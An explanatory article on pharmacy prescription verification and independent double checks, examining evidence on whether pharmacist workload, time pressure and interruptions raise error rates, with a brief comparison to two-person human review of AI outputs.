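# Pharmacist verification workload, failed independent double checks, and two-person review of AI outputs

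## What are prescription verification and an independent double check?

Prescription verification is the checking that pharmacy staff do after a prescriber orders a medicine and before the medicine leaves the pharmacy. It has two parts. In order verification, a pharmacist reviews the prescription or hospital order and judges whether the medicine suits the patient. In the final accuracy check, a pharmacist or a trained technician compares the filled prescription with what the prescriber ordered. For some medicines, many hospitals also have two nurses check the dose on the ward before one of them gives it. This is an independent double check if each nurse checks every required item separately and neither tells the other what to expect.

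### From the prescriber to the patient

Suppose a child on a hospital ward needs an antibiotic by injection. The child weighs 9 kg, and the doctor orders 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety website, counts children in hospital among the patients at higher risk of harm from medicines because many of their doses depend on weight. The recorded weight can be wrong. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), the federal guidance for inspecting US hospitals, requires each hospital to record weight in one standard way, because a mixture of pounds and kilograms leads staff to convert some figures and not others.

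The order then goes to a pharmacist for order verification, which British pharmacists call the clinical check. CMS expects this review before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in an emergency. The pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose, frequency and route suit this child, whether the chart already lists a medicine that does the same job, and whether the antibiotic could interact with anything else the child takes. The pharmacist also looks for allergies and for illnesses that would make the drug unsafe. Kidney function matters because the kidneys remove many drugs from the body, and when they work poorly, ordinary doses can build up to a harmful level. Software helps with part of this review. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes ordering systems that warn about duplicate medicines and about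 doses for patients with kidney impairment.

Countries differ in whether a pharmacist must review an order before the patient gets the medicine. Shermock and colleagues report that pharmacists in US hospitals verify nearly all orders in advance, and that nurses cannot take routine medicines out of the ward's automated cabinet until a pharmacist has verified the order. When they wrote, pharmacists in most of Finland reviewed a limited set of orders on weekdays only, and a nurse could give the medicine before the review.

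Once the pharmacist approves the child's order, a technician takes a vial from stock, labels it and passes it on for the final accuracy check. Skills for Health's *Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products* (2016), a British occupational standard, places this check after the clinical check and before release. The checker compares the drug, strength, quantity and label with the order. In US community pharmacies, according to *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023), the pharmacist does this by opening the bottle, comparing the tablets' marking, colour, shape and quantity with a reference, and checking the label. Tablets there have no standard appearance, and different strengths of one drug can look much alike. A dispensing error occurs when the pharmacy supplies something other than what the prescriber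 ordered.

Pharmacies differ in how many of these steps a second person checks. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003) noted that in Canadian hospitals, pharmacists usually checked orders that technicians had typed into the computer, but nobody routinely checked orders that pharmacists had typed. Some pharmacies checked only medicines bound for critical care, and a pharmacist working alone at night might dispense medicines without a second check. By contrast, the General Pharmaceutical Council, the British regulator, commended a pharmacy whose staff wrote on every prescription who had screened it, who had assembled it, who had checked its accuracy and who had handed it out.

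An accuracy check cannot catch an error in the prescription itself. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Who is accountable and responsible for supplying dispensed medicines* gives the example of a pharmacist who overlooks an overdose during the clinical check. Trained technicians then assemble, check and bag the medicine, and a different pharmacist hands it over with the prescription in view but also misses the overdose. The technicians may have done their part perfectly, since the package matched the prescription.

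The last check happens at the bedside, where the nurse confirms the five rights: the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. In many hospitals the nurse also scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. A departure from the order, the preparation instructions or hospital policy at this stage is a medication administration error. CMS points out that the five rights cover only this stage, so a nurse can follow all of them and still give a dose that someone got wrong earlier.

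### Single, independent and primed checks

The vial on the ward holds 100 mg of antibiotic per millilitre. The child needs 9 kg × 10 mg/kg = 90 mg, which is 0.9 mL. Suppose the nurse preparing the dose mistakes the parents' figure of 20 pounds for 20 kilograms. The nurse then calculates 20 kg × 10 mg/kg = 200 mg and draws up 2 mL, more than twice the right amount.

In a single check, only one person checks the work, and here that is the nurse who made the mistake. The nurse may well miss the error on a second look, because they still believe the wrong weight and will multiply by it again. *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, guidance from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service for British health organisations, still asks all staff to check their own work before handing it on, even when a colleague will check it next.

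In an independent double check, a second nurse calculates the dose without having heard the first nurse's answer or seen the first nurse's working. The second nurse opens the original order, reads 9 kg, works out 0.9 mL and only then looks at the syringe, where 2 mL is plainly wrong. U describes this calculation as done "from scratch". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, advises the second nurse not to consult the first nurse's verification until the second nurse's own check is complete.

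In a primed double check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks, "Two millilitres, agreed?" The second nurse sees 2 mL and agrees. The syringe does hold 2 mL, but nobody has asked how much the child should get. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, uses almost the same example, in which a nurse presents a syringe and a vial as "5 units of insulin" and asks a colleague to check it. The danger is confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects.

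A check may not be independent even when the second person does the arithmetic separately. U's column reprints the case of an infant who needed 0.068 mL of interferon. A pharmacist calculated the volume correctly but typed 0.68 mL into the computer, ten times too much. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation, also got 0.068, and then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The check failed at the comparison because the second pharmacist expected to see the answer they had just calculated.

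Two people who check against the same order can both miss an error in it. If the doctor had ordered 100 mg per kilogram by mistake, two nurses working separately from the order would both arrive at 9 mL. ISMP therefore wants the second person to do more than match items. Its checklist includes whether the drug fits the patient's diagnosis and whether the dose is appropriate for the patient's weight, age and laboratory results. ISMP also warns that some staff treat the procedure as a second signature. Hospitals can therefore record many double checks even though, as observers on wards have found, few are independent.

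### Errors made, caught and reported

Studies of checking use three easily confused counts. Errors made are all mistakes, whether or not anyone notices them. Errors caught are those somebody notices, ideally before the patient gets the medicine. Errors reported are those somebody enters in the hospital's incident system. AHRQ PSNet explains that a wrong heparin dose still counts as an error made if a pharmacist stops it before dispensing.

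The counts can differ widely. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues audited the medication charts of 7,785 patients at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had detected 580 of these (26.1%) and reported 25 (about 1%). The researchers also directly observed nurses giving 5,137 doses and counted 2,883 clinical administration errors, 144 of which were associated with actual harm to the child. None of these errors had been reported to the incident system.

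A hospital that counts incident reports before and after it changes a checking rule mostly measures how often staff report errors. U cites an Australian study of this sort, in which the number of reported errors was similar whether one person or two checked the medicines. If staff report errors as rarely as in the hospitals that Li and colleagues examined, the actual number of errors could still differ greatly between the two methods, in either direction.

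Detection rate avoids the problem if someone knows how many errors there were. Researchers usually know because they plant the errors themselves. If they hide ten errors in a set of medicines and a nurse finds eight, the detection rate is 80%. The number of errors found is not enough by itself, because a nurse who finds two errors in a month may have caught all the errors that occurred or only two out of forty. ISMP reports that people who seldom find a mistake while checking come to doubt that the checks do any good, but they cannot tell from their experience whether there were few errors to find or they missed many.

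Researchers often compare groups using an odds ratio or a rate ratio, and for both a value of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 double-checked doses contain an error and 25 of 100 single-checked doses do, the odds ratio is 20/80 divided by 25/75, or 0.75. A rate ratio divides one rate by another, which for the same doses gives 20% divided by 25%, or 0.80. The odds ratio of 0.75 therefore corresponds to 20% fewer errors, not 25%, and the difference between the two ratios grows as errors become more common. In a simulation trial with planted errors, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) found a rate ratio for detection of 1.11 in favour of independent double checks. This is a relative increase of 11%,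 which would raise a detection rate of 60% to about 67%, not 71%.

### Why hospitals adopted double checks

Johanna Westbrook, a health services researcher in Sydney and the first author of that trial, traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, in which a spare takes over if a component fails (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook, 2026). She says nobody tested the idea in clinical settings before it spread. U's column illustrates the expected benefit with a pharmacy that makes errors in 5% of prescriptions and a checker who misses 5% of those, so that only 0.25% of prescriptions reach patients with an error. This calculation assumes that the checker performs just as well on the errors that fooled the first person.

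ISMP notes that many staff worry about their own mistakes and see the double check mainly as a way to share responsibility for the medicine.

Hospitals usually reserve independent double checks for high-alert medicines, which ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* defines by how much harm errors cause rather than how often they happen. Typical examples are opioids, insulin, heparin (which stops blood clotting) and chemotherapy, all given into a vein. Intensive care, cancer and children's wards use double checks most, and some children's hospitals require them for most doses. ISMP, however, recommends against double-checking every high-alert medicine or every child's dose. It considers a barcode scan more reliable for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but sees a good case for a second person when a nurse programs an infusion pump. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service also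 considers double checks worthwhile for calculations, including very simple ones, but says that double checks detect errors and do not prevent them.

Human approval of AI outputs is similar to these checks. A pharmacy fills prescriptions quickly, an AI system produces text, code or recommendations even faster, and in both cases an organisation relies on a person to catch serious mistakes. Two-person review, in which an output or action can go ahead only after two people approve it, resembles the nurses' double check, and the European Union's AI Act has such a rule for some biometric identifications. The two fields have also begun to overlap. The eight pharmacists who advised Zheng and colleagues on a system that identifies pills from photographs generally wanted the AI to assist with verification and a pharmacist to step in depending on the medicine's risk and the system's confidence. One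 difference is that the second nurse can go back to the doctor's order and work out the answer again, whereas a person reviewing an AI's output may have no such document, and checking it independently may mean redoing much of the work.

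## Do pharmacists make more errors when they verify more prescriptions?

Pharmacists probably do make more errors when they verify more prescriptions, although field studies support this better for some errors than for others. Busier pharmacists seem to let dangerous drug combinations through more often and to question fewer prescriptions. It is much less certain whether they also supply the wrong drug or dose for a larger share of prescriptions, because most of the evidence comes from errors that pharmacy staff chose to report.

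Error rates have to be compared per prescription. A pharmacist who verifies twice as many prescriptions with the same care will make about twice as many errors in a day, but each patient is as safe as before. Working faster makes the check worse only if it raises the chance of an error on each prescription.

### Harmful drug combinations in US pharmacies

Some medicines that are safe alone are dangerous together, and pharmacists check for such pairs when they verify an order. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and Skrepnek, 2007) compared how often US community pharmacies dispensed these pairs. The data came from a survey of workload and staffing, combined with payment records of what each pharmacy dispensed. The 672 pharmacies filled a mean of 14.1 prescriptions per pharmacist-hour, or about one every four minutes. For each extra prescription per hour, the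 risk of dispensing a potentially harmful pair was about 3% higher.

The 3% is a relative increase. If it compounds, ten extra prescriptions an hour multiply the risk by 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34. A pharmacy that dispensed 100 harmful pairs at 14 prescriptions an hour would then dispense about 134 over the same number of prescriptions at 24 an hour. Because it would also work faster, the number of harmful pairs per hour would rise by about 130%.

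The risk of error may not rise evenly between 14 and 24 prescriptions an hour. In *Law: Danger Behind the Counter?*, a course for practising pharmacists, Gianutsos (2025) cites studies in which errors increased significantly once volume passed 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. If there is such a threshold, an average of 3% per prescription overstates the effect of a little extra work in a quiet pharmacy and understates it in a very busy one. But Gianutsos describes an increase in the number of errors, which would rise somewhat with volume even if the risk per prescription stayed the same.

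The Malone study counted dispensed pairs of medicines that could interact, not wrong pills. A perfect final accuracy check would have passed these pairs if each bottle held what the prescriber ordered. Some of the pairs may not have been mistakes. A pharmacist may have phoned the doctor, who decided to keep both medicines and watch the patient closely, and the claim would look the same as if nobody had noticed the interaction. Malone and colleagues did not examine whether the combinations harmed anyone.

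Busy pharmacies also differ from quiet ones in other ways. They may serve sicker patients, who take more medicines and so have more pairs that could interact. Staffing and the level of automation also predicted how many interactions a pharmacy dispensed. Comparing pharmacies therefore cannot show how speeding up affects the same pharmacist, which needs to be tested in laboratory experiments that set the workload.

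Misses of this kind are common, whether or not workload affects them. Gianutsos describes an undercover investigation in which *Chicago Tribune* reporters took pairs of interacting prescriptions to local pharmacies, and 52% of the pharmacies failed to warn them. The reporters knew how many warnings to expect because they had planted the interactions, but the three field studies of workload had no count of the problems pharmacists should have caught.

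### Errors per shift and errors per order in Houston

Hospital pharmacists can verify orders much faster than community pharmacists fill prescriptions. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) covers a large Houston hospital from July 2011 to June 2012. Its 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 verification errors through the hospital's voluntary reporting system. That is 4.87 reported errors per 100,000 orders.

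*What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* (Pharmacy Times, 2015) summarizes a journal study that Gorbach and colleagues published in 2015. Pharmacists had 2.58 reported errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. The rate on the busiest shifts was more than four times the rate on the quietest.

Much of that increase would occur even if pharmacists took the same care over every order. Suppose a pharmacist makes one error in every 10,000 orders at any pace. In 100 shifts of 150 orders, the pharmacist makes 1.5 errors in 15,000 orders. In 100 shifts of 500 orders, the pharmacist makes 5 errors in 50,000 orders. Errors per shift more than triple even though the error rate per order is unchanged.

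Dividing each rate by the number of orders does not solve this problem, because the results contradict the study's overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders. If we take 150 and 300 orders as the middle of the two lower bands and assume 500 for the top one, the division gives about 17, 28 and 22 errors per 100,000 orders. All three are far above the overall rate, which is impossible because an average cannot be lower than every figure in it.

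The most likely explanation is that "shift" means different things in the workload figures and the error rates. Gorbach measured workload as the average number of orders per pharmacist per shift, but a "shift" in the error rates is probably a day, evening or night for the whole pharmacy. The study year had 366 days, or 1,098 such shifts, so 92 errors would be 8.4 per 100 shifts, in line with the published rates. A split of 4 errors in 155 shifts, 53 in 628 and 35 in 315 would reproduce all three rates and add up to the right totals, though other splits would too.

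If this reading is right, dividing by one pharmacist's orders leaves out the orders verified by everyone else on duty. The pharmacy handled about 1,720 orders per shift, enough for roughly five pharmacists at the workloads in the study. The table below repeats the calculation assuming five pharmacists on every shift. Its third column applies the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders throughout, to show how many errors to expect if pharmacists were equally careful at every workload.

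| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts | Expected errors per 100 shifts with unchanged care | Reported errors per 100,000 orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100–200 (taken as 150) | 2.58 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 201–400 (taken as 300) | 8.44 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Over 400 (taken as 500) | 11.11 | 12.2 | 4.4 |

The number of reported errors is close to what we would expect if pharmacists were equally careful at every workload. Errors per order rise from the lowest workload band to the middle one and then fall, but the lowest band's rate may be based on only a few errors. If that band did contain 4 errors in 155 shifts, two more reports would have raised its rate by half.

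The number of pharmacists surely varied between shifts, which could change the comparison in either direction. With three pharmacists on the quiet shifts and six on the middling ones, the rates would be 5.7 and 4.7 errors per 100,000 orders, so the busier shifts would be slightly safer. With six on the quiet shifts and four on the middling ones, the rates would be 2.9 and 7.0. Gorbach found that error rates differed with the number of pharmacists on duty, between days, evenings and nights, and between weekdays and weekends. The workload bands alone therefore do not show that verifying more orders made each order riskier.

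The Houston study counted only errors that staff reported. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the study showed how "remarkably safe" order verification was, but that depends on the 92 reports being close to the true number of errors. In the Australian children's hospitals that Li and colleagues audited, staff reported about 1% of potentially serious prescribing errors. The errors and the hospitals were different, but if Houston's staff had reported the same share, the true number would have been about 9,200, or nearly 490 per 100,000 orders.

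The severity of the reported errors also suggests that many went unreported. The rates in Pharmacy Times work out to about 19 near misses, 71 errors that reached the patient without causing harm, and 2 that caused harm. If nurses and other pharmacy staff were catching a good share of bad orders before the patient got the medicine, near misses should have been more common. Either the later checks caught little, or staff seldom reported mistakes after someone corrected them.

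Underreporting would distort the comparison only if the share of errors that staff report varies between shifts. A pharmacist with 450 orders to verify has less time to fill in a form than one with 150, which would lower the share reported on busy shifts. But a busy shift may also have more colleagues around to notice a mistake, which would raise it.

According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015), 31 of the 50 pharmacists had at least one reported error, so the errors were not confined to a few people. The other 19 had none. If all 50 had verified the same number of orders and been equally likely to err and to have their errors reported, only about eight would be expected to have none. Part-time work, or differences in skill or in how readily people reported errors, could explain the gap. Pharmacists who had worked at the hospital longer tended to have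 fewer errors, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Suggestions and recorded errors in Taiwan

In a larger study, *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020) used monthly records from two big hospitals in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. The hospitals had about 394 pharmacists between them and dispensed some 464,000 prescriptions a month, a mean of 52 per pharmacist per working day. Pharmacists in Taiwan do all the dispensing themselves because the rules prohibit help from technicians.

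The researchers tracked how many suggestions pharmacists made to prescribers, such as lowering an antibiotic dose for a patient with poor kidney function, and how many dispensing errors staff recorded. There were about 30 suggestions and 8 recorded errors per 10,000 prescriptions.

The suggestion rate was about 2% lower for each extra prescription per pharmacist per day. Workload fell from 53 prescriptions a day to 47 over the study, and the suggestion rate rose by 12%, close to the 14% expected from six fewer prescriptions. But during those years the hospitals were also improving their prescribing software, and pharmacists' clinical training was changing. Both could have increased the number of suggestions even if workload had not fallen.

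For each extra prescription, pharmacists made about 4% fewer suggestions after automatic warnings about allergies or drug interactions. The software had already identified these problems, but the pharmacist still needed time to review the warning and propose an alternative. Shao and colleagues conclude that busy pharmacists may fail to review even problems that the software flags.

Suggestions about simple data-entry mistakes, by contrast, rose by about 2% with each extra prescription across all seven years. The researchers took this as a sign that pharmacists could still catch easy errors when busy. That result looks fragile, because when they analysed 2012–2015 and 2016–2018 separately, these suggestions fell as workload rose in both periods.

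Fewer suggestions in a busy month could also mean that doctors made fewer mistakes, or that pharmacists phoned the doctor and never entered the suggestion in the system. Even so, the drop fits with the Malone study, where busier pharmacies dispensed more of the drug combinations that a pharmacist should question.

The dispensing errors are harder to interpret. Over the whole period, each extra prescription per day was associated with about 4% fewer recorded errors. Shao and colleagues call this "deceptive" and suggest that busy pharmacists reported fewer of their errors, especially in the early years, when the reporting system was less convenient. In 2016–2018, each extra prescription per day was associated with about 0.9% more recorded errors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03% to 1.7%, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. The increase came from wrong-drug errors,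 which rose by about 1.5% per extra prescription, while wrong-quantity errors hardly changed.

Changes in reporting could have distorted the later result as well as the early one, although better software may well justify some extra trust in the later one. The later increase is so small that a slight change in reporting could create it or hide a larger one. If true errors rose by 2% in a busy month and the share that staff recorded fell from 50% to 49%, the number of recorded errors would barely change.

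The hospitals' incentives make such changes likely. A pharmacist could earn up to 100 Taiwan dollars, about US$3.30, for reporting a suggestion. The hospitals also told pharmacy directors to take points off a pharmacist's performance rating for an unreported dispensing error. That penalty could apply only if the error was discovered some other way, so pharmacists had less reason to report errors they thought nobody else would notice. Workload could therefore affect the counts of reported suggestions and reported errors differently even if pharmacists' accuracy never changed.

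The gap between the hospitals is stronger evidence of a reporting problem. One recorded a mean of 366 dispensing errors a month and the other 22, or about 13 and 1 per 10,000 prescriptions. Pharmacists at both hospitals handled about the same number of prescriptions a day and used the same reporting system. It is more plausible that the two groups reported errors differently than that one was ten times as accurate as the other. The first hospital accounted for 94% of the recorded errors, so the combined figures mostly describe what happened there.

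Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure underreporting, but they consider it a minor problem because the trends were consistent over time. Consistent trends are weak evidence for this, since a hospital that misses nine in ten errors every month will also produce them.

Studies from elsewhere suggest that only a small share of the errors in Houston and Taiwan were recorded. Gianutsos cites a recent systematic review of 62 studies that put dispensing errors at 1.6% of prescriptions, or 160 per 10,000. This is 20 times the rate in Taiwan and more than 300 times the rate in Houston. Definitions vary widely, and the Houston study counted only errors in order verification, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

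### Mandatory error reporting in California

Compulsory reporting ought to help. California recently became the first US state to require pharmacists to report every prescription error, according to *California is 1st state to require pharmacists to report errors* in Becker's Hospital Review. Under the California Business and Professions Code, a community pharmacy must report an error within 14 days of discovering it, and the reports are confidential. The requirement covers errors from September 1, 2025 onwards.

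The first results came in the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026), which counted 9,653 error reports by the end of 2025, from fewer than half (2,536) of the 5,361 registered pharmacies. In the first three months of 2026, 2,270 pharmacies reported another 8,911 errors, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026). The board expects the number to keep growing as more pharmacies register, since about one in six of those covered by the law had not yet registered.

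These numbers are still low. The pharmacies that reported any errors in early 2026 reported about four each over three months. Gianutsos puts the US totals at 6.7 billion prescriptions a year and about 60,800 retail pharmacies, or very roughly 27,500 prescriptions per pharmacy every three months. If 1% contained an error, the low end of the range Gianutsos considers reasonable, a typical pharmacy would make about 275 errors in that time. This estimate is crude, and pharmacies can report only the errors that somebody discovers, but it is nearly 70 times the reported number, so many discovered errors could still be going unreported.

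The reporting form has an optional question about staffing, which pharmacies answered in 1,216 of the reports from 2025. Of these, 83.3% said the pharmacy had its regular staff at the time and 15.5% said it had fewer than usual. To tell whether short staffing makes errors more likely, we would also need to know what share of all prescriptions pharmacies filled while short-staffed. If that share were 5%, those prescriptions would be about three and a half times as risky as the rest, but if it were 25%, they would be only about half as risky.

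"Regular staffing" may not mean enough staff, either. Gianutsos cites a survey by California's pharmacy board in which 91% of chain pharmacists said they lacked the staff for adequate patient care. A chain pharmacist could truthfully report regular staffing on a day when the workload was far too high.

Some reported errors also have little to do with verification. Almost a quarter of the 2025 reports involved the wrong patient, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices found that the most common specific type was handing a customer someone else's bag. A cashier can do this even when the pharmacist has verified the prescription correctly. To measure the effect of workload, California would need to separate such errors from those missed at verification, then compare the missed errors with the number of prescriptions each pharmacy handled.

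### Limits on prescription volume

Some governments have set limits without waiting for better evidence. Shao and colleagues report that Japanese law allows a pharmacist to handle at most 40 prescriptions a day. Taiwan's hospital accreditation standard for large medical centres is 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions per pharmacist per day. Shao and colleagues describe their hospitals' mean of 52 as above the recommended level, but whether it is depends on the mix of inpatient and outpatient work. A hospital whose pharmacists spent 60% of their days on inpatient prescriptions and 40% on outpatient ones could average 52 without exceeding either limit.

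American proposals usually set an hourly limit. Over 30 years ago, the National Pharmacists Association recommended a maximum of 15 prescriptions an hour. Gianutsos writes that Chicago's city council approved a limit of 10 an hour in 2017, although the same passage also calls it a proposal. The measure would also have required at least 10 hours of technician time for every 100 prescriptions filled.

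State rules have more often restricted hours than volume. A 2007 North Carolina law limits a pharmacist's workday to 12 continuous hours and requires breaks on shifts of six hours or more. Illinois adopted a similar 12-hour limit in 2020, with a 30-minute meal break and another 15-minute break for pharmacists who work six hours or longer. California's error-reporting law instead lets the pharmacist in charge of a retail pharmacy set staffing levels to prevent fatigue and distraction. None of these rules limits how quickly a pharmacist can verify prescriptions during a shift.

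The numerical limits are hard to compare because a "prescription" involves different work in different places. Japan's limit of 40 a day comes to 5 an hour over an eight-hour day, while the US pharmacies in the Malone study averaged 14.1 an hour. A Houston pharmacist who verified 400 orders in an eight-hour shift averaged 50 an hour, but that pharmacist was reviewing orders on a computer, while a pharmacist in Taiwan also had to prepare the medicines without a technician. A limit of 40 a day that is reasonable in Taipei might therefore be far too low in Houston.

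Prescription counts also leave out much of what tires or distracts a pharmacist. US pharmacy staff gave more than 270 million vaccinations between February 2020 and September 2022, and some chains promise customers to fill prescriptions within a set time. Verifying ten prescriptions an hour could be easy on a quiet morning but dangerous during a vaccination clinic with the phone ringing.

None of the three field studies tested a workload limit. According to Drug Topics, the Houston researchers said more work was needed to find a safe maximum number of orders per hour. The Taiwanese study comes closest, because the accreditation standard there was part of a wider effort to reduce workload, and the two hospitals increased their pharmacist numbers by 13%. Pharmacists then made more suggestions, but the study had no comparison hospital without the standard. Shao and colleagues also contradict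 themselves on dispensing errors, describing a decreasing trend in one passage and a slight rise in the error rate in another.

Limiting how many prescriptions pharmacists verify per hour is reasonable but unproven. Extra time seems to help pharmacists question prescriptions, which alone may justify hiring more of them, but these studies don't support choosing a limit of 10 an hour over 15 or 20. A proper trial would plant the same errors in pharmacies with and without a limit and count how many the pharmacists caught. Counting reported errors could make an effective limit look like a failure, because pharmacists with more time might report more of their errors.

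## What happens to a pharmacist's check when time is short?

Checkers who have less time for each prescription miss somewhat more errors, and they may not notice that their work has worsened. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors. In the larger of the two described here, a pharmacist working alone caught about 83% of the planted errors. That rate depended much more on the kind of error than on any pressure the researcher added.

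### Sixty seconds per order instead of a hundred

In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task* (Reilley, Grasha and Schafer, 2002), 102 trained college-age volunteers checked simulated prescriptions for two hours. Some had 72 orders to check, or 100 seconds each, and the others had 120, or 60 seconds each. Error detection was modestly lower and much more variable at the faster pace, and participants had particular trouble with data-entry mistakes. Family's doctoral thesis, *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy* (2013), adds that the faster group missed significantly more label errors and that detection rates in the experiment ranged from 65% to 98%.

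The greater variability may matter as much as the lower average. If half the checkers in a pharmacy catch 95% of errors and the other half catch 65%, the average is 80%, but an error that reaches one of the weaker checkers is seven times as likely to get through as one that reaches a stronger checker.

After the task, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The researchers expected higher ratings from the faster group, but the difference was not significant. This is a problem wherever checkers judge their own pace, because pharmacists who rely on feeling overloaded to know when to slow down will not slow down if they don't feel that way, and they will not know when they have missed an error.

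There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Each volunteer worked at only one pace, so none could compare it with a slower session, whereas a working pharmacist can compare a busy day with a quiet one. Family also points out that the participants were psychology students and that neither the prescriptions nor the medicines were realistic.

### What one pharmacist catches

In Family's own experiments, 104 community pharmacists and 93 pharmacy students each did the final accuracy check on 50 filled prescriptions in a mock dispensary, in two sessions of 25. Five of the 50 contained a planted error. Most participants had 25 minutes per session, or one minute per prescription, with a timer counting down. The limit was tight, since people in a pilot had taken about 30 minutes without one, but not extreme, since hospital pharmacists in other research averaged 45 seconds per item.

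Pharmacists caught 82.6% of the errors and students 75.7%. Only 35% of the pharmacists found all five errors. If every pharmacist had the same 83% chance of catching each error, about 39% would have found all five. That is close to the actual figure, so the misses probably did not come from a few careless people.

Pharmacists were far better at spotting the wrong medicine than the wrong label. None of them missed a package that contained the wrong strength, but half missed a wrong drug name on one of the labels. If we weight each planted error by how often pharmacists checked it, they caught about 97% of errors in the contents and 63% of errors on labels. Family suggests this is because packages differ in colour, weight and feel, while pharmacy labels look much the same.

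Many of the label errors would not have harmed a patient. One that worried Family was on a box of pethidine, a strong opioid. The prescription called for one or two tablets every four hours, but the label said four times a day. The error was missed by 30% of the pharmacists who checked it and 96% of the students. The patient would have had less pain relief rather than an overdose, but a pharmacist who misses this error could presumably miss the reverse.

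The 83% figure thus depends on the mix of errors Family chose, and may also be too high for everyday work. One prescription in ten contained an error, compared with 1.6% in the review Gianutsos cites, and people who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one. In Family's pilot, participants did no worse when 10% of the items contained errors than when 24% did. But the pilot had only 25 participants, and even its lower error rate was several times 1.6%.

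### Adding pressure

Family tried to make the check harder in two ways. In one experiment, half the participants had to remember six two-digit numbers while they checked, and the other half had to remember one. Pharmacists caught 81.9% of errors with six numbers and 83.1% with one. But many participants could not recall all the numbers afterwards, so they may have stopped trying to remember them and concentrated on the medicines.

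In the other experiment, a researcher interrupted or distracted half the participants six times per session, either with phone calls asking questions such as "what is eight times fourteen?" or by looking round the door without speaking. Pharmacists caught 80.8% of errors when interrupted and 84.7% when not, while students did slightly better when interrupted. Neither experiment found a significant effect, but Family had planned them to detect only large ones. With about 26 pharmacists in each group and five errors per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of four percentage points.

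The interrupted participants also got 30 minutes per session instead of 25, to make up for the time they lost. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of broken concentration, but it removed the added time pressure that interruptions create for a pharmacist with a queue of patients.

The larger changes came between the first session and the second:

| Group | Errors caught, first session | Errors caught, second session |
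|---|---:|---:|
| Pharmacists remembering one number | 88.5% | 76.3% |
| Pharmacists remembering six numbers | 89.7% | 75.0% |
| Pharmacists with interruptions | 89.7% | 69.9% |
| Pharmacists without interruptions or a timer | 80.1% | 89.7% |
| All pharmacists | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| All students | 72.1% | 80.1% |

Students improved in the second session, perhaps because they were learning the task, and felt less time pressure and frustration. Pharmacists as a whole got worse, but they were not running out of time. They cut their average time from 24.1 minutes to 21.2, or from about 58 seconds per item to 51, and rated the time pressure lower.

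Family found that the pharmacists' ability to tell errors from correct items hardly changed, but they seemed to want more evidence before reporting an error. Their concentration and motivation scores also fell. Family tentatively suggests that they became less engaged in a repetitive task, though the correlations behind this explanation conflict.

The only group of pharmacists that improved was also the only one without a countdown timer. Its conditions were otherwise almost the same as those of the group that had to remember a single number. That group's error detection fell by 12 points. Pharmacists may therefore have hurried because they could see a clock, even when they had minutes to spare. This is only a guess, because Family did not assign pharmacists to these two groups by a single random draw, and each person's score for a session depended on just two or three errors.

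The pharmacists' overall workload ratings did not change significantly between sessions, even though they worked faster and caught fewer errors, which fits what Reilley and colleagues found. Students were partly an exception. In the first session, those who reported a workload above the median caught 67% of errors, while the rest caught 78%. The difference disappeared in the second session. Feeling overloaded may be a much more useful warning for beginners than for experienced checkers.

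### Interruptions in a working pharmacy

Flynn, Barker and colleagues (1999) studied interruptions in a setting where they did take up time. They filmed 14 pharmacists and 10 technicians in a hospital's outpatient pharmacy over 23 days in 1992. An investigator compared each filled prescription with the doctor's written order and found 164 errors in 5,072 prescriptions (3.23%). Four in five errors were wrong information on the label, the kind that the pharmacists in Family's study found hardest to catch.

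The researchers counted an event as an interruption if it made a worker stop, and as a distraction if the worker responded but carried on. The error rate was 6.65% for sets of prescriptions with an interruption and 5.67% for sets without one. For distractions, the rates were 6.55% and 5.64%. Both differences are small. At the same error rate as the others, the interrupted sets would have contained about 65 errors instead of 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

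When Flynn and colleagues instead added up the interruptions and distractions in each half hour, they did find an effect on errors. They suggest that workers who return to an interrupted prescription have to look over what they have done to decide what to do next. This means they recheck their own work and may catch a mistake.

The pharmacist still has to make up the time lost to an interruption. After a two-minute phone call, they might carefully recheck the prescription on the counter and then rush the next three to catch up. Any extra errors would be in those three, which the researchers would have classed as uninterrupted. The harm would then show up in a comparison of half hours but not of individual sets.

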